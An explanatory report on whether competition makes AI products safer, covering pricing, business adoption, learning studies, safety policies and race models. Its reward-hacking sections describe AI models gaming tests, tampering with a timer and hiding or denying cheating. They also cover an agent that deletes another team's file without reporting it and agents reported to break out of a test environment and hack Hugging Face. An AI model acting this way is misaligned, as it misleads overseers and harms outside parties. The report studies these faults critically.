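In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's answers. In October, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, so it can earn money from a conversation without putting an advert in it.

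Anthropic's largest rivals have therefore not copied its pledge. If Gemini gets adverts too, people who want to avoid them will have fewer free chatbots to choose from, and OpenAI will risk losing fewer users if it shows more adverts.

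## Tools for coding and study: when buyers can check the result

A company that asks a model for software can run it the same day and buy from another developer if the software keeps failing. Competition has served customers like this best, bringing them lower prices and better products. ChatGPT's free users, by contrast, cannot test whether advertising has changed its answers.

### How fast prices have fallen

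*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a paper for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold drop in a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

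Prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Their figures do not separate the two causes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate them by using models that anyone can download and host, since sellers of these models have little room for a mark-up. It attributes about threefold of the five- to tenfold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition.

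Some of the fall in price may also be a subsidy from investors. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss. Prices could rise again if investors stopped covering those losses. Another reader objected that finishing a real job also takes retries and a person to approve the work, and that these costs probably fall more slowly. Even so, a 13-fold fall is big enough that customers would still be better off after large corrections.

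### Business customers who switched

In late 2025, many businesses were paying more for Claude than its rivals would have cost. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, found that they did so mainly because Claude was better at tasks they cared about, especially coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for work on spreadsheets and presentations after finding that it handled them better. The drug company Novo Nordisk compared many models before building a system around Claude, which cut the time needed to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes.

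Anthropic's executives told Kahn that safety helped sales, because customers want a model that follows instructions, rarely invents facts and doesn't leak secrets. Customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic for this reason. These safety features protect the buyer. A bank has a direct interest in keeping its records private, but a less direct interest in whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon.

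Ramp, which provides company cards and handles invoices, tracks AI purchases by more than 70,000 American businesses. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data in May 2026, when 41% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had already missed several monthly sales targets that year after losing ground in coding and business products.

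By July the figures were 43.5% and 39.7%, but OpenAI's sales to these customers were growing faster. 方 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of the text that businesses bought from AI models and 23% of their spending. Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the text and 11.4% of the spending, so it cost about twice as much as Sol for the same amount of text. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thought that developers were turning to Sol because it was good, and that Fable 5 had disappointed given its price and the rule that Anthropic must keep customers' data.

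Ramp's customers include many technology companies and few of the largest corporations, so these percentages do not describe the whole market. They do show buyers reconsidering their choice within months. Businesses can do this because they use models through an API, so changing supplier may take only a small change to a program. They can give two models the same task, see which model's program runs, and count the failures. A business loses money when a program breaks, so it has good reason to find out why.

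### How developers responded to coding models that cheated

Developers train coding models partly by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests. A model can earn the reward by writing a good program or by exploiting a weakness in the test. Suppose the task is to sort any list of numbers, and the test checks only whether 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. Satisfying a check while defeating its purpose is called *reward hacking*.

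Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, became known for writing code to fit the tests instead of solving the problem. Programmers complained about this behaviour, which Anthropic had acknowledged in the technical document it published with the model. In May, the company advertised in *Introducing Claude 4* that its new models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them.

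OpenAI's o3 had a similar fault. The research organisation METR found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one case, the model had to make a program faster and instead tampered with the timer. When METR asked o3 whether the user would have wanted this, it answered no all ten times. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and reported that the new model misled users about its work in 2.1% of answers, down from 4.8% for o3.

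This looks like a race to the top. Customers noticed a fault, and within about six months both companies were advertising that they had reduced it. The companies had other reasons to act, since a model that cheats on tests also spoils its developer's own experiments, but they probably wouldn't have put the improvement in a product announcement unless they thought customers cared.

The fault did not disappear. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints about AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software. Its 3,607 reports include 217 of reward hacking and 45 of tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and they leave out any cheating that users missed.

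Government testers found the same behaviour. In July 2026, all five leading models that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested on hacking exercises cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or broke the rules.

In December 2026, Gray Swan published a comparison that buyers could use. Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table takes its figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's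 *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
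| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that led Ramp's figures, made the seven models that cheated least. We would expect this if business customers punish cheating. But Google and xAI also sell coding models, and competition did not bring theirs to the same standard. Their customers may have cared more about price or speed, or may not have noticed the difference.

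Suppose an engineer closely inspects 50 tasks completed by a coding model and recognises every cheat. If the model cheats on 8% of tasks, she has a 98% chance of finding at least one case. If it cheats on 0.8%, her chance is 33%. If she recognises only one cheat in ten, the chances fall to 33% and 4%. A buyer should therefore discover a very dishonest model quickly but may never learn which of two fairly honest ones is better.

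Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that neither human inspectors nor AI judges reliably detect cheating by AI models, and instead plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a computer can record when a model uses one. NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that solved test problems by finding information they would not have had in real work, which an inspector who saw only the correct answer would have no reason to suspect.

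A careless check can encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A company that runs agents in teams and looks only at test results may therefore get more cheating from the same model than one that reads the code.

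### Rinehart's case that rivalry improves alignment

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this optimism to AI safety in general. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026), he argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better tools for *alignment*, the effort to make models act as people intend. The "bottom" in his title refers to falling rates of bad behaviour, so he is describing a race to the top.

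His main evidence comes from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model takes another through long, realistic scenarios to try to provoke deception, flattery or sabotage. A third model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said Petri gave his team its first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number they could try to improve with each version. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored much better during 2025, even as they became more capable.

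Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier, so if we stopped trying things, we would also stop learning how to manage the danger. Rinehart admits that nobody can guarantee the trend will continue as models grow much more capable, and he calls xAI "a different story altogether".

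That exception weakens his case, because xAI faced the same rivals and the same pressure to release models. The Petri scores show that alignment improved while companies competed, but the improvement could also have come from researchers who wanted it for its own sake and finally had a way to measure it. Petri measures flattery, among other things, and users had rewarded OpenAI for it, so if a company reduces flattery, competition for users is an unlikely reason.

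Rinehart's argument works best when the buyer suffers from the fault and can trace it to the model. In Gray Swan's storage scenario, the person who gave the instruction got the free space, but a different team lost its file. InternetUA reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test. Hugging Face could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription to those agents. Buyers who fear being sued or embarrassed may still avoid a supplier whose agents harm outsiders, but only if the harm becomes known.

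### What students and programmers fail to learn

A student who uses a chatbot for her homework can see that it is finished, and often that the answers are right, but it is much harder to see what she would have learned by doing it herself.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

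During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the books-only group. Pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

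The researchers gave GPT Tutor correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while GPT Base got many of the problems wrong. Some of the gap may therefore come from bad information, not just from the chatbots' different willingness to give answers. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which reduces that problem but makes copying more tempting.

A well-designed AI tutor can improve learning, not just avoid harming it. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) report in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a class on the same material, and in less time. The comparison covered only two lessons, but it shows that AI need not replace the effort of learning.

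Anthropic ran an experiment on adults, even though an unfavourable result could hurt sales of its coding product. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. They randomly gave half the programmers an AI assistant, then tested everyone on how the library worked. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the test, compared with 67% for the group without it. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

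Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain the ideas scored 65% or more. Participants chose their own approach, so more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. The experiment was also small and lasted about an hour. It measured how people learn something new, not whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

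The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers need this skill to catch a model that cheats, so a company whose junior staff learn everything through an assistant may slowly get worse at judging what it buys. Its managers would see the finished programs every week but might not notice the loss of skill for years.

### Study modes

Between April and August 2025, three companies released features that resemble GPT Tutor. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities on 2 April, in which Claude asks students questions to guide their reasoning. On 29 July, OpenAI opened study mode to ChatGPT users, including those who don't pay. Google added Guided Learning to Gemini on 6 August, and Anthropic made its learning mode available to everyone later that month.

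The dates fit a race to the top, but copying can't explain all of them. Google is unlikely to have built its feature in the eight days after OpenAI's launch, and it had been working on models for teaching since at least 2024. Anthropic's decision to extend its mode beyond universities looks more like a response to the other two. The feature is also easy to copy. OpenAI said study mode runs on written instructions to the model that teachers and education researchers helped draft, so a competitor could offer something similar without a new model.

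Each company had a commercial reason to offer a mode that teaches. Universities buy chatbot subscriptions for thousands of students at once and worry about cheating, so a teaching mode makes the subscriptions easier to sell. Students may also keep using the assistant they learned with when they start work. Google gave students in several countries a free year of its paid plan on the day it launched Guided Learning.

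Students can switch the modes off, which limits their benefit. In the Turkish experiment, pupils could not get GPT Tutor to give them the answers, but students can leave ChatGPT's study mode and ask again. OpenAI launched the mode without a way for parents or teachers to lock it on. Suppose that ordinary ChatGPT lowers exam scores by 17%, as GPT Base did, and that study mode does no harm. If students use study mode for a fifth of their homework, and the harm is proportional to their use of ordinary ChatGPT, the average loss falls only to about 14%. The students who choose study mode may also be those who would have done the work anyway, which would make the benefit even smaller.

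To show how much good these features do, the companies would need to publish what share of study conversations use study mode, how often students leave it in the middle of a problem, and how they perform later without help. Launching the feature doesn't show this, and a company gets some benefit from announcing it whether or not students use it. A student with an assignment due at midnight can compare two chatbots by how quickly each one finishes it, and study mode makes a chatbot worse by that measure.

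A school could change this by buying only products that let teachers keep the mode on during coursework. Failed exams also hurt the school, so it has more reason than a tired student to choose the slower tool. But it controls only the accounts it pays for, and pupils can use a free chatbot at home.

### Memory and the cost of leaving

Even customers who can judge a product may stay with a worse one if switching is difficult. Chatbots have become harder to leave as they have begun to store information about their users. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory for selected facts in 2024, and in April 2025 extended it to draw on all of a user's past conversations. A user who switches to a new chatbot may have to explain her job, her allergies and how she likes her reports laid out all over again.

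Suppose she would need six hours to give a rival assistant the information her current one has, and the rival would save her 20 minutes a month. She would need 18 months to recover the time, and both products will have changed by then. Her current supplier can therefore offer a somewhat worse product without losing her. If she could move her history across in half an hour, she would recover the time in six weeks.

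Companies have begun to compete by making it easier to switch assistants. Anthropic brought memory to Claude's individual subscribers in October 2025 and let them import memories from another chatbot or export Claude's. To import them, the user asks the old assistant to write out everything it has stored about her and pastes the answer into the new one. In March 2026, Anthropic extended memory to free users and promoted the import tool to people who wanted to switch. That month, Google added a similar tool to Gemini that could also import an archive of past conversations.

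ChatGPT lets users download such an archive, which holds everything they wrote, but they still need a rival that can use the file. Import tools help most with this, and companies trying to win customers have a reason to build them. An export tool mainly helps a company's customers leave. The company with the largest chatbot has the most to lose from good exports and the least to gain from imports, so we should expect its smaller rivals to lead, as Anthropic and Google did.

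Written memories can transfer a user's preferences to a new assistant but not the old one's manner, which is what many of GPT-4o's admirers missed.

Business customers can become locked in too. Replacing one model with another through an API is fairly easy, but many companies now build agents on a supplier's platform, which manages their tools, instructions and records. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 33% of businesses named OpenAI's platform as their main one, 24% named Google's and 11% named Anthropic's. Anthropic was ahead in Ramp's data at the time, so the company that most businesses pay is not necessarily the one they build on. A business may have to rebuild and retest its agents before it can leave a platform, even if it can see that a rival's model cheats less.

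## Safety policies that rivals copied and later loosened

In the earlier cases, a bad product mostly harmed the people who used it. AI developers also worry about catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control. Most of the victims would not be customers of the company responsible, so they could not protect themselves by choosing a safer product. Amodei argues that competition can make AI safer for people who aren't customers too.

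### Amodei's argument

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei held it back for more safety testing because he did not want to start a race to build more powerful systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

Amodei compared his position to the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. "I want to change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma," he told Perrigo in 2024. His plan has four steps.

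1. A company takes serious precautions and still builds one of the best models.
2. It gains from doing so. Amodei expects customers, regulators and the people it wants to hire to prefer it. Jack Clark, another founder, said, "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money".
3. Rivals can no longer claim that the precautions are unaffordable, and come under pressure to match them.
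4. Governments turn the shared practice into law.

The second step is the hardest because business customers pay for reliability they can observe, while a safeguard against biological weapons does little for them and can get in the way. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei imagines someone who says he is taking a virology class and asks how to make a particular plasmid, a small ring of DNA. A terrorist could tell the same story, so the model has to treat the request as a possible threat. But if it refuses a real student, he may switch to a rival model that answers.

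Amodei recognizes that the market leaves out people "outside the market transaction who didn't consent", and he says Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets it do the right thing for them. That status allows the company to give up profit for safety, but it does not make safety profitable.

An episode in early 2026 gives the second step some support. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Consumers can reward a principled refusal that makes the news, but few will hear about a safeguard such as a biology filter.

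### What rivals copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

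OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic's policy, though Meta took 17 months to publish its own.

The order of publication fits a race to the top, but governments were also pressing companies to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to do so before a summit in Paris the following February, and Meta published its framework that month. Governments may have learned what to ask for from Anthropic's example, in which case the example spread through government pressure rather than competition for customers.

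Companies can also copy a rival's safety policy more easily than its safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticizes Meta's rules for treating a model as crossing a danger threshold only if it provides every capability needed to carry out the threat, so that a model that helped with one important step towards a weapon would not count.

To comply with its safety policy, Anthropic built *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and activated them in May 2025 with its third level of safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons. It also says the policy sped up work on important safeguards inside the company by making them a condition of launching a model. The classifiers are the best evidence for Amodei's argument, because they protect outsiders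 and cost their developers money.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their promises

In April 2025, OpenAI released a second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company wrote in a blog post that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", then "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause allowing such adjustments.

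The clause has a reasonable basis. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will inconvenience honest customers and stop few attacks. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the overall risk had grown, and being more protective than a reckless rival is a low standard. If several developers had clauses like this, all the others could use one company's lapse to justify loosening their own safeguards.

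Anthropic replaced its own policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally." It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

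An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
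| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitments in the second and third rows put a race to the top in writing. But Anthropic does not promise in any row to delay when it is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment.

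Rivalry was only one reason for the revision. Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Slower laboratory studies would finish only after more powerful models were available. Some of the highest safeguards were also more than any one company could achieve alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

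The company must also now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and set public safety goals and grade itself against them. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders therefore learn more about what Anthropic is doing, but have less assurance about what it will do when safety measures would hurt its business.

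### The critics and the companies' replies

In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned against relying on this kind of competition. He accepts that customers' complaints push companies to fix untrustworthy models, but objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. He cites Meta's 17-month delay as evidence that the race is slow, and wants laws to set a minimum that every developer must meet.

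This matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary product faults. If four of five chatbots become more honest, a user can choose one of the four, but a bystander is still exposed to the fifth company's mistakes. Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 5.4%. Halving the risk at all four careful developers lowers that total only to 5.2%, while halving it at the careless one lowers the total to 2.9%.

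Adler notes that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that a race to the top would be enough. The last step in Amodei's plan is government rules, but until governments adopt them, each company can rewrite its safety policy. In 2024, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that such policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute to campaign on the dangers of powerful technology, blames the companies for the lack of rules. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios after Anthropic's revision. He argues that the companies stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. He called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked "such a big game about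 safety".

Anthropic puts more of the blame on governments. It says that federal policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, but that its framework helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. OpenAI told its own critics that it would not use its clause lightly and would still be more careful than the rival that triggered it.

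### Why companies race when they expect to lose by it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Companies might be expected to stop pursuing AGI once they think it will probably hurt them.

 Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead found that companies may keep going.

In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of companies, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but companies race anyway "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026).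 A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race.

Suppose four evenly matched companies are racing to build AGI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. There is a 30% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out the prize and make every company lose 300. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. A company that drops out still faces the catastrophe and can expect −90. If it stays, it also has a one-in-four chance of winning, so it can expect −90 + 0.25 × 70, or −72.5. Each company therefore stays in the race, even though all four would be better off if nobody built AGI.

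A worse catastrophe does not change the decision. If each company lost 600 in the catastrophe, dropping out would yield −180 and staying −162.5, so staying would still be better by 17.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same argument against the common belief that a large enough danger will restrain the race.

The danger cancels out only if one company's departure leaves the risk unchanged. In the first example, a company should drop out if doing so would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to below about 24%. Anthropic believes stopping while others continue could make the world less safe. Some of its critics think its powerful models intensify the race, in which case its departure would reduce the risk. Much of the dispute over whether a safety-minded company should compete depends on estimates of how its departure would change the risk.

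The model also supports Amodei's conclusion in another way. If a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, even if no customer rewards it. Anthropic's original promise to pause was a more convincing commitment than its current policy, which lets it pause when it sees fit. The argument also depends on rivals sharing the fear of catastrophe. A developer that considers the danger imaginary may treat a competitor's pause as a chance to get ahead.

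Economists disagree about whether fewer companies would be safer. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that looser restrictions make a company's technology stronger and that the least restricted technology determines the risk for everyone. In the model, a company that is more careful than its least careful rival makes its own technology weaker without reducing the risk, so all the companies end up with equally loose restrictions.

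Two competitors are the worst case in that model if companies fear disaster much more than they want to win. Suppose evenly matched companies have chances of winning proportional to their strength. If there are two and one becomes 10% stronger, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%. If there are ten, its chance rises only from 10% to 10.9%, so it has less to gain from taking extra risk to become stronger. The result is the opposite in the later model because more companies split a fixed pool of resources and race to finish first.

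Competition can even make companies too slow to release a system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release a system now or test it first. Early release wins market share, so both may release too soon. But if their technologies are similar and testing reveals little, each may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which is realistic for a chatbot that flatters its users but not for a model that thieves have already copied.

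### The delays of 2026

For two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its next models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI said it needed time to improve monitoring and security because future models might be much better at hacking. Smaller training runs continued.

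In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but because of faults that paying customers would have noticed.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed rules and announced a delay. Anthropic had put off *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models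 to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes a passage that describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have much less effect on the danger, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

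These events give some support to the idea that companies raise one another's safety standards. OpenAI held back training first, and Anthropic did so a few months later, although Anthropic's policy did not require it. But Anthropic did not present its delay as a response to OpenAI's, and both companies faced the same rapid growth in their models' capabilities. A competitor matching the six weeks would be stronger evidence, but by 5 December competitors had had only five days to do so.

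The companies' appeals for legislation suggest that they do not expect setting an example to be enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei wants in law, including outside testing, employee-like access for evaluators, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In the Chicago model, a company may want rules like these because they also slow its rivals, so each company can spend more on safety without falling behind. The firms in Ichihashi and Kim's model would similarly gain from a common limit on addictiveness.

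A company might also want rules that burden its competitors more than itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Amodei had rejected a similar charge in 2024, telling Perrigo that much of what Anthropic advocated would not help large companies.

When OpenAI announced its pause, it also asked California to require developers to monitor their most advanced models during training. OpenAI was already expanding this monitoring at its own expense. The request could have had two motives, since such a law would spread the safeguard to companies that had not copied it and would also make OpenAI's rivals pay for it.

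## Lawsuits and laws modelled on tobacco

People who don't recognise a harm in time to stop using a product may still be able to sue its maker. In the 1990s, lawyers for American states and smokers accused cigarette companies of designing an addictive product, hiding what they knew about it and recruiting minors. Lawyers have since made the same three charges against social media companies and, more recently, against the makers of chatbots.

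Social media companies had a defence that cigarette companies lacked. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what their users post. Lawyers therefore sued over the design of the apps, including endless feeds, videos that play automatically, constant notifications and filters that alter people's faces. A plaintiff who argues that these features kept her on Instagram for hours doesn't have to blame any particular post.

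### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

This approach first went before a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that at school she would run to the bathroom to count the "likes" on her posts, and that she developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes an internal Meta document on winning over teenagers, which reads "we must bring them in as tweens". Another internal document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that if people were having a bad experience, "why would they keep using the product?" This is the usual argument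 for a race to the top, which assumes that people leave products that make them unhappy.

The companies pointed to medical records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a cause of Kaley's problems. They also argued that nobody has proved social media causes mental illness. Google added that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social network.

On 25 March, the jury found both companies negligent, splitting 10–2 on questions about their design, according to the Daily Journal. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It also found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million to punish them. Meta must pay 70% of the total. The jurors had to decide only whether the apps were a "substantial factor" in her suffering, a standard that allows for other causes. The verdict concerns one woman and does not establish how often these apps harm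 teenagers.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its apps and failing to protect young users from predators. The state sued under its consumer protection law, so it could win by showing that Meta had deceived the public.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta and Google both appealed in July, Huamani (2026) reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*. Meta expects to win on Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech, so a higher court could still reject the distinction between design and content.

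No second Los Angeles jury has tested it. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection for the next trial (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap, the remaining defendant, settled three days later.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children, lied about the danger and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and the court made no finding on them.

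Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, so some reports give a total of $18 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). About 30% of the $18 billion depends on what Meta's competitors do.

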